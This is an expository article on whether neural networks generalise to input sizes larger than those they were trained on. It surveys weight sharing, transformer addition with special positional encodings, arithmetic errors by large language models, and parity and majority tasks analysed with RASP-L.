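# Do Neural Networks Work at Input Sizes They Were Never Trained On?

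## What it means for a network to work at input sizes it never saw

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, an algorithm repeatedly takes an example, runs it through the function, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. An example's input size is the number of elements in it, such as digits in a sum, tokens in a text, nodes in a graph, or cells in a maze. The training size is the largest input size among the training examples. A network shows size generalisation if it stays correct on inputs larger than the training size, or simply of a different size. People who work on text and other sequences usually call this length generalisation.

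The question matters in practice because small examples are easy to produce and label, while the inputs people want help with are often large. It also matters in theory because it bears on what a network has learned. A child who understands long addition on three-digit numbers can add thirty-digit numbers, slowly, because the procedure does not depend on the number of digits. If a trained network can do the same, that is some evidence that its weights carry out a procedure of the same kind. If it fails, they carry out something else that gives the same answers as addition on short numbers.

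### Why a plain network cannot take a larger input

A dense, or fully connected, layer is the simplest building block of a network, and it cannot process an input larger than the one it was built for. Each of its units computes a weighted sum of all the input coordinates, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ for a list of ten numbers, and passes the result through a fixed curve. An eleventh number would have no weight to multiply it. The number of missing weights grows quickly with input size. *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, counts a billion weights for a layer of 1,000 units that reads a one-megapixel greyscale photograph. If that photograph were one pixel taller and one pixel wider, the layer would need about two million weights it does not have.

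Padding lets a network accept longer lists than it was trained on. A layer built for 1,000 numbers can train on lists of ten, with zeros filling the other 990 places. But back-propagation, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the value that came in through it, so the weights for those 990 places never change.

The psychologist Gary Marcus built an argument on this property in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998). He trained networks to copy ten-digit binary strings, using only even numbers, which end in 0. On odd numbers, the networks failed to copy the last digit. Given ten ones, they output nine ones followed by a 0. Adding hidden units or layers and changing the learning rate made no difference. Because the last input was always 0 in training, the weights leading out of it never changed, and the target for the last output unit was always 0.

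The cognitive scientist Jeff Elman, whose models were among those Marcus criticized, wrote in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* that the unused weights instead tend toward zero. Marcus seems to be right that plain back-propagation leaves them at their random starting values. They drift toward zero only if training includes an extra term that shrinks all weights, as many training recipes do. The difference hardly matters for a longer input, because a random weight adds noise and a zero weight gives the new element no effect.

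### Weight sharing

Weight sharing removes the obstacle by using the same learned parameters at every position, node or step. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) compares the common building blocks of neural networks by what they reuse. A dense layer reuses none of its parameters. A convolutional layer slides one small filter across an image, so a larger image only means applying the filter at more positions. A recurrent layer reads a sequence one element at a time and applies the same update to its internal state at each step.

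A graph network computes the new state of node i as f(xᵢ, Σ g(xᵢ, xⱼ)), where the sum runs over its neighbours j. The learned functions f and g are the same for all nodes and edges, so the same network can process a graph of six nodes or six thousand.

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, also share weights. The same learned matrices compute the attention between every pair of tokens, so a longer text has more pairs but needs no more matrices. A transformer also needs a positional encoding, a signal for each token's position, which can cause its own problems on longer inputs. *Any-Dimensional Invariant Universality* (2026) adds to the list networks for sets and point clouds, as well as neural operators, which work on physical fields sampled on grids of varying fineness.

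In all these designs, a fixed set of parameters defines a sequence of functions, one for each input size, as *On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes. Training at one size tests only the function for that size.

### The mean of ten numbers

A model with a single weight, w, can show what goes wrong. It adds up its inputs and multiplies the total by w, so it accepts a list of any length. Suppose it is trained to return the mean of ten numbers. That mean is their sum divided by 10, so training drives w to 0.1 and the error to zero. If the model is then given 1,000 numbers that average 5, their sum is 5,000 and it returns 500, which is 100 times too large. In general, for a list of n numbers, the output is n/10 times the true mean. Training on more lists of ten would not help, because the model's error on them is already zero.

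No single w gives the mean at every size, but a model with a more flexible architecture can still fail. Suppose the model also uses the length of the list, n, and multiplies the sum by a + b/n, where a and b are learned weights. It can now give the mean at every size, with a = 0 and b = 1. But training on lists of ten only requires that a + b/10 = 0.1, and infinitely many pairs satisfy that. One of them is a = 0.1 and b = 0, which repeats the earlier failure by multiplying the sum by 0.1 at every size.

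The training procedure determines which pair the model learns. If gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill on the error, starts from zero, it ends at about a = 0.099 and b = 0.0099, and the model's output is still 99 times too large at size 1,000. From a random start it ends elsewhere on the line, and the chance of hitting the correct pair exactly is zero. Adding some lists of twenty to the training data leaves only the correct pair, because they require a + b/20 = 0.05, and only a = 0, b = 1 meets both conditions.

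Real architectures run into the same thing. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) takes the task of counting the edges in a graph, which a graph network with a single layer can do at every size. After training on graphs that are too much alike, such a network ends with probability 1 at a solution that fails on other sizes. Nor does it help to favour small weights, a common way of steering training toward simple solutions, because in general the correct solution does not have the smallest weights. (In the toy model it doesn't either.)

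So data at one size fit many rules that disagree at other sizes, and something other than the data has to determine which rule the network learns. Battaglia and colleagues use the standard term inductive bias for whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution over another that fits equally well. The architecture and the training procedure both contribute to it. Variety in the data instead reduces the number of rules that fit.

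In *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) study how much data would be enough. They point out that examples at one size carry no information about another unless one assumes some link between the right answers at the two sizes. They then assume a very strong link, which is that the true rule is a weighted combination of patterns, such as an average or the frequency of a small subgraph, with the same weights at all sizes.

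Even then, learning can require very many examples. If the contribution of patterns shrinks only polynomially as they become more complicated, the error at the training size falls as a power of the number of examples, but the error across all larger sizes falls only as a power of the logarithm of that number. If the error is proportional to 1/log n, where n is the number of examples, halving it requires squaring n, for example from a thousand to a million. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that no learning method can do better for the class of rules as a whole, though the ordinary rate returns if the contribution shrinks exponentially and fast enough. These are worst-case results over a class, so a particular task may well be easier.

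### New sizes, new combinations, new values

A test can differ from training in ways other than input size. The model with w = 0.1 handles ten numbers in the millions perfectly even if it trained on numbers below 1, although it fails on new sizes. A test can also combine familiar features in new ways. *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (Li, 2022) gives the example of a model that trains on blue rectangles and green triangles and must then recognise a blue triangle, which is no larger than the training inputs. This ability is usually called systematic generalisation, which in its wider sense means applying a learned rule to every case the rule covers.

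Earlier writers did not keep these apart very well. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can think one thought can also think closely related ones, and that neural networks did not explain why. Ten years later Marcus tried to say exactly where networks fail. He defined an input as inside the "training space" if each of its feature values occurred somewhere in training. For a network trained on 101 and 011, the string 111 is inside this space, although it is new. For a network trained only on even numbers, an odd number is outside. Marcus claimed that feedforward and simple recurrent networks, the two most popular kinds at the time, cannot generalise outside this space when trained by back-propagation.

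In one example, a network learns to predict which side of a balance beam will tip, using a separate input unit for each peg. Marcus argued that if the network trains on beams 100 units wide, it will fail on beams 104 units wide.

Elman replied in the same year that the claim conflated two things. A network that trains on two-dimensional inputs has no way to handle a third dimension, "nor should it", any more than people should see infrared. Elman was more interested in whether a network can use a familiar word in a new role. In a simulation with 1,000 sentences of an artificial language, the word "boy" never occurred as a direct object. After 5,000 training steps, the network still assigned "boy" a low probability after "the girl talks to". After 10,000, it predicted "boy" there, because the word was otherwise used like "girl" and "Sue". With much more training on the same sentences, the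 prediction weakened again.

That is a good answer about combinations but a less convincing one about size, because a longer string is not like a new sense organ, and people who can copy nine digits can copy ten. Marcus's own paper contains a better answer, a "moving window" that passes the digits of a string one at a time through a single input unit and a single output unit. It copies strings of any length, and its method would now be called weight sharing. Marcus didn't count it as a counterexample because he thought it merely implements a symbolic program ("repeat for each bit: copy it"). Whether that is fair matters for theories of the mind, but it matters less for size generalisation, since the device works under either description.

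In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2018) revived the debate with modern networks and a benchmark called SCAN. It is a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump left", each of which a network must translate into a sequence of actions. Lake and Baroni tried 180 recurrent architectures. When they held out a random fifth of the commands for testing, the best architecture got 99.8% right. Then they trained on all commands that need at most 22 actions and tested on the rest, which need 24 to 48. The architecture that did best across the experiments got 13.8% right, and the best on this test got 20.8%.

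Some of the drop in accuracy came from the networks ending their outputs too early. When Lake and Baroni supplied the correct output length, the two figures rose, but only to 23.6% and 60.2%. Length in this test means output length, since no command is longer than nine words. The test does not isolate size, because the longer outputs also involve new combinations. For example, "Jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" takes 25 actions, but it also joins two kinds of phrase that never occurred together in training.

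The difficulty with length persists in recent work. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that transformers trained directly on SCAN failed on the length split, while a modular system trained on randomly generated grammars was nearly perfect on every split. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), accuracy on the length split declined as outputs grew, after both ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

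### Three standards of success

How well a network must do on larger inputs depends on what someone wants to use it for, and people apply at least three standards.

The least demanding standard is high average accuracy on random larger inputs. This is easy to measure but can mislead badly. For example, a network that must decide whether two strings of 1,000 binary digits are identical might have learned to compare only the first 20. Two random strings agree on their first 20 digits about once in a million, so the network is almost never wrong on random pairs. It is also right on all identical pairs, so adding more of them to the test doesn't expose the flaw.

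A stricter standard is correctness on structured inputs, which testers choose because they have a pattern that random sampling almost never produces. Here, those inputs are pairs that differ only in the last digit, and the network gets every one wrong. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that models with equal accuracy on ordinary held-out data can behave differently under targeted stress tests, depending on choices as arbitrary as the random seed. This standard can miss failures if testers don't think of the right pattern.

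The strictest standard is a proof that the network is correct at all sizes, but such proofs differ in what they guarantee. Tahmasebi and Weber's guarantee holds at every larger size at once, but it bounds an average error, so the network could still be badly wrong on rare inputs. *Any-Dimensional Learning by Sampling* (2026) bounds the error at all sizes by the error at one training size, for both the worst case and the average. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may also not hold on a real computer. In 16-bit floating-point numbers, a running total of fives stops growing at 16,384, because the next available number is 16 higher and adding 5 rounds back down. A model with the correct rule for the mean would therefore still give the wrong answer on a long enough list.

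Nobody can test a network on every large input, since there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ pairs of 1,000-digit strings alone. If the inputs in use resemble the random ones in the test and an occasional error does little harm, a high average may be enough. But if the network checks passwords, an attacker chooses the inputs and needs to know only the first 20 digits to get in. Structured tests would catch that flaw at the sizes tested. They would miss a network that compares the first 1,000 digits and ignores the rest, unless they included longer strings, and even then a network could still fail just past the longest string tested. Ruling that out requires knowing what procedure the weights carry out.

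## Addition of longer numbers

Column addition repeats the same step in each column. To add 653 and 49, a child writes the units under the units and works from right to left. In the units column, 3 + 9 is 12, so the child writes 2 and carries 1. In the tens column, 5 + 4 + 1 is 10, so the child writes 0 and carries 1. In the hundreds column, 6 + 1 is 7, so the answer is 702. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the digits in column i and cᵢ is the carry into it, the answer digit is the last digit of aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ. The next carry is 1 if that total is at least 10, and 0 otherwise.

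To add numbers of any length, a network must align digits of equal place value and pass on carries. In 612 + 45, the 6 and the 4 both come first in their numbers, but the 6 counts hundreds and the 4 counts tens. Carries can travel any distance. 44,444 + 55,555 is 99,999, but if the last digit of either number goes up by one, the answer is 100,000 and every digit changes. Adding the digits within a column is easy, since two digits and a carry make only 200 cases, and short numbers cover them all. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* that the main difficulty is finding the right digits to add.

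### Where a digit stands in the string

Attention ignores order unless something supplies it. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, proved that a one-layer transformer without a positional encoding predicts the same first answer digit however one shuffles the question. They calculated that such a network can get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums right, and 0.13% of five-digit sums. (Deeper networks can partly recover the order, because in the usual design each token receives information only from earlier ones.)

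An absolute positional encoding gives each position its own vector and adds it to the vector of the token at that position. Many networks learn these position vectors during training. If no training string is longer than 63 tokens, training never adjusts the vector for position 64. Marcus found the same fault in weights whose input was always zero.

A relative encoding adjusts the attention between two tokens according to the distance between them. One version, ALiBi, reduces the attention score by an amount proportional to the distance, so distant tokens count for less. Rotary encoding, common in open large language models, rotates each of the two vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to its position. Their positions then affect the comparison only through the distance between them.

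Distance alone isn't enough to align the digits, because the relevant distances change with the length of the numbers. Suppose both numbers have n digits and all digits are written units first. When the network is about to write an answer digit, the two digits of that column are n and 2n + 1 tokens back. In training on up to 20 digits, the larger distance never exceeds 41, but at 31 digits it is 63. Worse, the token 31 places back belongs to the second number in a 31-digit sum but to the first number in a 15-digit sum.

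*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025) describes the general obstacle as a mismatch between how tokens are paired with positions in training and in longer strings. The errors in addition are consistent with this. When Zhou and colleagues trained networks on ten digits and tested them on eleven, the networks often summed digits next to the correct ones.

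### The Neural GPU and long carries

Other networks learned to add much longer numbers than they had trained on before transformers did. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015), by Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever, introduced the Neural GPU and reports that it learned long binary multiplication from examples. The network is named after the graphics processor, a chip that does many small operations in parallel. It slides the same small filters along the whole input n times for an input of length n, so longer inputs get more steps of computation.

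Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, trained Neural GPUs on numbers of up to 20 digits. The successful ones got more than 99% of much longer random sums right, even though a single wrong digit in a 100-digit answer counted as a failure. But most of the networks trained on decimal numbers became unreliable when a carry had to travel more than about six digits.

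A random test almost never contains a sum with a long carry. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten, so it passes through k columns in a row with probability 10⁻ᵏ. A carry through six columns occurs in about one in 20,000 random 100-digit sums. Sums with long carries are therefore structured inputs, though they are easy to write by hand.

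Adding long carries to the training data raised the limit but did not remove it. With 20-digit numbers, which can contain carries of at most 20 digits, the networks then usually handled carries of 20 digits but not 30. Price and colleagues also trained one decimal addition network 1,121 times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples. In 94% of the runs, the error rate passed 50% at carries of seven to nine digits. Another 5.5% handled carries of at least 33 digits, and the best run reached 112. From this distribution, they estimated that it would take 200 million runs to find a network that works at 1,000 digits.

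Multiplication had a similar weakness. One network with under 1% error on random pairs of 100-digit numbers could compute 2 × 2, but not when 99 zeros preceded each 2. Another got 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits wrong when they had zeros in front. Different runs failed on different padded pairs, so averaging several networks would remove those errors, but not the errors on long carries, because all of the networks made them.

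### Fifteen digits, then twenty

Transformers did worse at first. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) used T5, a transformer already trained on a large amount of text. It could split similar numbers differently, such as 132 into 1 and 32 but 232 into 23 and 2, which made addition harder. With 1,000 training examples, it got no five-digit sums right. Labeling each digit with its place value, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0", raised accuracy to nearly 100% for numbers of up to 15 digits.

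Three sizes of T5, the largest with 3 billion parameters, trained on adding numbers of up to 15 digits and then got none of the sums right at 20 digits. More data didn't help much: a 770-million-parameter model trained on up to 30 digits got between 20% and 50% right at 60 digits, whether it had 100,000 examples or 10 million. Only the largest model clearly succeeded, getting 98.8% right at 60 digits after training on up to 50.

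In one wrong answer to a 60-digit sum, the model wrote the place labels correctly from 10e60 down to 10e38, then skipped the next ten places and continued correctly from 10e27 to the end. Nogueira and colleagues found such skips across model sizes and training lengths, which suggests that the models failed at tracking places rather than at adding two digits.

### Reversed digits, index hints and random positions

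Reversing the answer makes carries easier. A language model writes from left to right, so in the ordinary order it begins with the leading digit, which may depend on a carry from the rightmost column. If it writes 207 instead of 702, each digit depends only on its own column and the one just finished. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) reports that this change alone raises accuracy and reduces the number of examples needed. However, Zhou and colleagues report that the longest sums solved in that work were no longer than the longest in training, a ratio of 1.0.

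Nogueira and colleagues had even found that reversing the digits lowered accuracy. At 60 digits, their 220-million-parameter model got 86% of answers right in the ordinary order and none in reverse. One possible reason is that, in the ordinary order, the first place label fixes the answer's length before the model writes any digits. With reversed digits, the model must predict at the end that more digits remain.

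Index hints make alignment easier by marking digits of the same place value with the same letter. With hints, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. The network can find the two earlier places where the same letter occurs and read the digit that follows, instead of having to measure a distance. In training, the sequence of hints starts at a random point in a fixed list of 102 symbols, so that short sums use all of them over the course of training. The hints make the string about twice as long.

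Randomised positions apply the same idea to the encoding. During training, the program labels the tokens with increasing numbers drawn at random from a range wider than any test will need, instead of 1, 2, 3 and so on. A four-token string might get the positions 4, 19, 57 and 130, and over many examples the network is trained on positions from the whole range.

Zhou and colleagues combined all three with a relative encoding called FIRE. FIRE divides the logarithm of the distance between two tokens by the logarithm of the later token's position, with small adjustments, so the result lies between 0 and 1 at any length. After training on sums of up to 40 digits, their best network got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. Without index hints, none of the encodings they tried worked on longer numbers. Network size mattered little, and a network with 5 million parameters did better on 100-digit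 sums than one with 268 million.

### Giving matching digits the same position

In 2024, two groups built digit alignment into the positional encoding. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, wrote all numbers in reverse and gave each digit a learned vector for its place within its own number. All units digits then share one vector, and all tens digits share another. They started counting places at a random value between 1 and 100 in each batch of examples, so that short numbers also trained the vectors for high places.

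With this encoding and some repeated layers, networks trained on numbers of up to 20 digits reached up to 99% accuracy at 100 digits. They also solved sums of 120 digits, which is about where the range of trained positions ends. The method is still limited to positions seen in training, but the designer can set that limit in advance. In multiplication, the encoding gave near-perfect accuracy on factors of up to 15 digits, the size used in training.

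Position coupling, the method of Cho and colleagues, is nearly the same idea. They pad the shorter number with zeros and reverse only the answer, so the example becomes 653 + 049 = 2070. If the random starting point is 6, the digits of each number get positions 6, 7 and 8, and those of the answer get 8, 7, 6 and 5. Single-layer networks trained on numbers of up to 30 digits got more than 95% right at 200 digits, the longest length tested.

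How far a network gets depends on its training size, and not in simple proportion:

| Longest numbers in training | Longest solved with index hints and randomised positions, Zhou and colleagues | Longest solved with position coupling, Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 | 70 |
| 20 digits | 25 | 135 |
| 30 digits | 45 | 200 (longest tested) |
| 40 digits | 100 | 200 (longest tested) |

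The two columns are not strictly comparable. Cho and colleagues count a length as solved only if the median run gets more than 95% right, while Zhou and colleagues' main result is the best of ten runs. But when Cho and colleagues tried index hints in their own set-up, the networks handled no more than 50 digits and failed completely at 70 and above.

Cho and colleagues also proved that a transformer with position coupling, one layer and two attention heads can add numbers of up to 2^⌊(d−17)/2⌋ − 2 digits exactly, by constructing its weights. Here d is the number of coordinates in each token's vector, and d = 57 is enough for more than a million digits. *ALTA* (2024) gives an addition program that its compiler turns into transformer weights. The compiled network needs N + 2 layers for numbers of N digits, and it was right on every sampled pair from 1 to 50 digits. These results show that transformers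 can represent addition of very long numbers, but not that training will find such weights.

In one trained network, Cho and colleagues found attention patterns much like those in their construction. One head reads the two digits of the current column. Another computes the carry from three tokens in the column before: its two digits and the answer digit already written there. If the two digits add up to 9, the column passes on a carry only if it received one, in which case its answer digit is 0 rather than 9. The network can therefore move a carry through fifty columns by applying the same local rule fifty times. The Neural GPU has no written answer digits to use, so it must move the carry through its internal state.

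This is a good reason to expect less trouble with long carries, but the accuracy figures don't confirm it, because they come from random sums. Zhou and colleagues tested 1,000 sums at each length, and there is only about a 4% chance that 1,000 random 100-digit sums include a carry through six columns.

Golowich and colleagues give a more general reason why the method works. They prove that an idealised transformer's accuracy carries over to longer strings if each new token depends on a small, fixed number of earlier ones. In reversed addition, five earlier tokens are enough to determine each new digit: the two digits in each of two columns and the previous answer digit. The proof also requires locality, roughly that the relevant tokens lie near one another, but position coupling removes that condition.

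The drawback is that someone has to know in advance which tokens belong together. The grouping is obvious for addition but less so for multiplication, where a middle digit of the product depends on many digits of both factors. Cho and colleagues got the method to work on longer products only with the second factor fixed at two digits, and they left general multiplication and ordinary language for later work.

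A network can write out its intermediate steps instead of relying on a special encoding. In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024), the network copies both numbers at every step and marks off the digits it has just used. For 4324 + 139, it adds the 4 and the 9, writes a carry of 1 and an answer digit of 3, and continues with 432 and 13. The digits it needs next are always the last ones left in each number. With a suitable relative encoding, this method reached 98% accuracy on 100-digit numbers.

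### How much depends on the random seed

The ten networks behind Zhou and colleagues' main result trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. All ten were perfect at the lengths they trained on, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied enormously. According to McLeish and colleagues, it ranged from near-perfect at 100 digits to zero at 90. Changing only the order of the training examples also made a large difference. Penalizing large weights more strongly reduced the variation slightly.

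The toy model of the mean would predict this. One can't tell the good runs from the bad ones by their error on short sums, so someone who wants a network to add 100-digit numbers has to test it on 100-digit numbers.

Later methods seem to give steadier results. McLeish and colleagues describe theirs as fairly consistent and report the mean of three runs, while Cho and colleagues report the median of eight. However, within each run, Cho and colleagues kept the saved version of the network with the lowest error on 200-digit sums, so long sums helped to choose the network even though it was not trained on them.

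### Training on longer material

Two further methods train the network on longer strings, but not on longer sums with correct answers. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained networks on two related tasks at once, with longer inputs for one of them. The networks then handled longer inputs on the other task too. The effect appeared in arithmetic, string and maze tasks, and it was stronger when the two tasks used the same attention heads. This result fits the view that position is the main obstacle, because a network can learn to find its place in long strings from one task and use that ability in another.

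In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) had an ordinary transformer with no positional encoding produce its own training data. They began with correct examples of reversed addition up to 16 digits. The network then answered 50,000 sums of 17 digits, trained on its own answers, moved on to 18 digits, and so on. This works if a network that is reliable at one length is nearly always right at the next. After enough rounds, the network was almost perfect up to 100 digits.

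Errors can build up because a wrong answer in one round becomes training data for the next. With digits in the ordinary order, accuracy collapsed within ten rounds. This order is harder partly because addition in it has no short program in RASP-L, a small programming language modelled on transformers. Lee and colleagues had noticed that wrong answers tend to be too short, so they discarded answers much shorter than the longest in the batch. The network then went from 10 digits to 70 with more than 98% accuracy.

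Multiplication needed a stricter filter. Lee and colleagues first trained the network on products of up to 5 × 5 digits with the steps written out. Without filtering, it got only 13.7% of 6 × 6 products right after seven rounds. They then trained five networks in parallel and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On 5 × 6 products, this raised the share of correct training answers from 31% to 93.3%. Combined with the length filter, it led to near-perfect results at 9 × 9, and with a faster schedule the networks reached 10 × 10.

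Neither filter checks answers against the correct ones. A vote removes mistakes that differ between networks, such as the Neural GPU's errors on zero-padded products. It would keep a mistake that all five networks share, like the failure on long carries that the Neural GPUs had in common. By the time the network adds 100-digit numbers, it has trained on 99-digit ones, so it extends its range in many small steps rather than one large one.

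### Large language models

Large language models learn addition from whatever sums their training text contains. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested several models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which newer models have since replaced. Each model was given 100 random pairs of numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits, with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Without code execution, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most already made a fair number of errors at 20 digits.

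Most errors came from aligning digits and carrying, the two parts of column addition that depend on length. Bie and colleagues counted an error as misalignment if at least the first six digits of the answer matched the sum produced by shifting one number by up to ten places. They counted it as a close carry error if the first wrong digit was off by one because the model carried from a column total of 9 or failed to carry from a total of 10. Together, these two types made up 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by GPT-5. Close carry errors were more common than misalignment for Claude Opus 4.1, but not for the other two models.

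Some of the misalignment seems to come from how models split numbers into tokens. GPT-5 splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so a 20-digit number becomes six groups of three and one of two. It was significantly more accurate when the number's length was a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which appear to group digits in the same way, most often misaligned the numbers by exactly three places, or one token. However, models that treat each digit as a separate token tended to make more misalignment errors overall.

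*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) summarises Wen and colleagues' explanation of the carry errors. A model that writes the leading digit first has to estimate the carry from all the columns to the right. The carry is the sum of those column totals, weighted by 1/10, 1/100 and so on from left to right, then rounded down. Three columns that each total 9 give 0.999, so there is no carry. If the last column totals 10 instead, the sum is exactly 1 and there is a carry. A network that represents this sum only approximately will sometimes get the carry wrong, mostly when the sum is close to the value at which the carry changes.

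Bie and colleagues found that close carry errors often occur as if they were independent. In that case, a model that gets each close carry wrong with probability p gets all n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so a 75-digit sum has about 15. With p = 0.01, the model gets all of them right in 86% of such sums. A 1,000-digit sum has about 200 close carries, and the model gets them all right only 13% of the time. To reach 99% at that length, it would need a p of about 0.00005. The formula fit Gemma 3 27B best, while several other models made fewer errors than it predicted at the last close carry.

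This failure differs in kind from the Neural GPU's. The Neural GPU failed almost every time on a rare pattern that random tests missed, whereas here every sum has a small risk of error at many points, which random tests easily reveal if the numbers are long enough.

Later measurements concern multiplication, which is harder than addition. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) tested models from the Gemini, Qwen, OpenAI and xAI families, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B. It scored each problem's difficulty as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits, which gives 16 for 47 × 36 and 100 for two five-digit numbers without zeros. Accuracy was often near zero for problems that scored above 100. The models could read the numbers almost perfectly from text, images or sound, so the errors came from the calculation.

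Bolton and colleagues gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems, from single digits up to three digits by four, without letting them write out steps. Qwen3.5-0.8B got 60.8% right, Qwen3.5-2B 56.4%, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 50.4%, Gemma-4-E2B 28.8% and Llama-3.2-3B 25.0%. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, that digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. A mistake in column multiplication would not usually keep the digit correctly odd or even, so the model probably combines several partial estimates of the answer.

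In tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more accurate when it could run code. It usually wrote a short Python program, and Python adds whole numbers of any length exactly. The remaining errors came when the model didn't use the tool or miscopied the result. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models have improved at arithmetic and now often use such tools for larger calculations. The network then doesn't have to track carries, but it still has to copy both long numbers into the program and the sum into its answer.

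## Parity, majority and copying in longer strings

Transformers trained on short strings of 0s and 1s can usually still tell whether a longer string has more 1s than 0s (majority), but they do no better than chance at telling whether its number of 1s is odd (parity). The two tasks look equally easy, since anyone who can count can do both. The order of the digits doesn't matter in either task, so neither needs the alignment that makes addition hard.

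### What one digit does to an average

Attention weights sum to one, so a head that weights all tokens equally computes an average, which here is the share of 1s. Changing one digit always reverses the parity answer, but in a string of length n it moves the average by only 1/n. If 5 of 10 digits are 1s and one of the 0s becomes a 1, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If 500 of 1,000 digits are 1s, the same change raises it only from 0.5 to 0.501.

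The layers after attention must therefore turn the average into an answer that switches between "even" and "odd" at every step of 1/n, which is 10 times at length 10 and 1,000 times at length 1,000. The same average can also require different answers at different lengths. An average of 0.5 means five 1s at length 10, which is odd, but 500 at length 1,000, which is even.

For majority, the output needs to switch only once, where the fraction of 1s passes 0.5, whatever the string's length. A network can still learn a slightly wrong threshold. If it switches at 0.505, it answers correctly for every string of up to 100 digits, so testing it on those strings would not reveal the error. It is wrong for about 12% of random strings of 1,000 digits and nearly half of those with a million.

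*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers have explicitly constructed transformers that compute parity, but that training has trouble finding them. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) attributes this difficulty to sensitivity, meaning how readily a change to one digit changes the answer. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) points out that parity is as sensitive as a function can be, because changing any one digit reverses the answer. A transformer that computes a very sensitive function must sit in a steep minimum, where a tiny change to the weights raises the error sharply. In experiments, the minima for parity became steeper as the training strings got longer, while those for majority hardly changed.

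### A programming language modelled on attention

Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP in 2021 as a language for writing down what a transformer can compute. A RASP program takes a sequence and returns one of the same length. Each line either applies the same function to every token or does what attention does, which is to select the earlier positions that meet some condition and combine their values. There are no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program for majority takes three lines:

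```
ones   = number of 1s up to this position
zeros  = number of 0s up to this position
answer = ones > zeros
```

For the string 1 0 0 1 1, the first line gives 1 1 1 2 3 and the second gives 0 1 2 2 2. The answer at the last position, which covers the whole string, is yes.

A RASP program can also compute parity, because a line may apply any function to a number, including one that tests whether it is odd. A network that learned this function as a lookup table from short strings would have no entries for larger counts. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) therefore defined a restricted version, RASP-L, that leaves out operations they expected to be hard to learn. Ordinary values must be integers that fit in one byte. A program may compare positions or move to the next one, but it may not add two positions or halve one.

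The majority program above is essentially the one they published, although their rules forbid comparing two separate counts. Their program for finding the most frequent token avoids the problem. At each position it counts the tokens so far that match the current one, and then it returns the token with the highest count.

### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to length-generalise on a task if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to do the task at all lengths, and the procedure must be expressible as a simple RASP-L program. The training data must also be varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them but fails on other inputs. The conjecture rests on the idea that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. Program length would then determine which rule a transformer tends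 to learn when several fit the training data equally well, as the two-weight models of the mean did.

They tested it on seven tasks:

| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Result on longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Near-perfect at 150 after training on up to 60 |
| Find the most frequent token | Yes | Median of 50% at 60 after training on up to 10 |
| Copy a string of distinct tokens | Yes | Perfect at 50 after training on up to 40 |
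| Sort | Yes | Strong at 50 after training on up to 35 |
| Copy a string of two repeating tokens | None known | Failed at 50 |
| Parity | None known | Chance at 5 tokens past the training size |
| Addition | None known | Chance at 5 tokens past the training size |

Variety mattered, as expected from the conjecture. When all the counting examples had the same length, the network did not generalise to other lengths at all.

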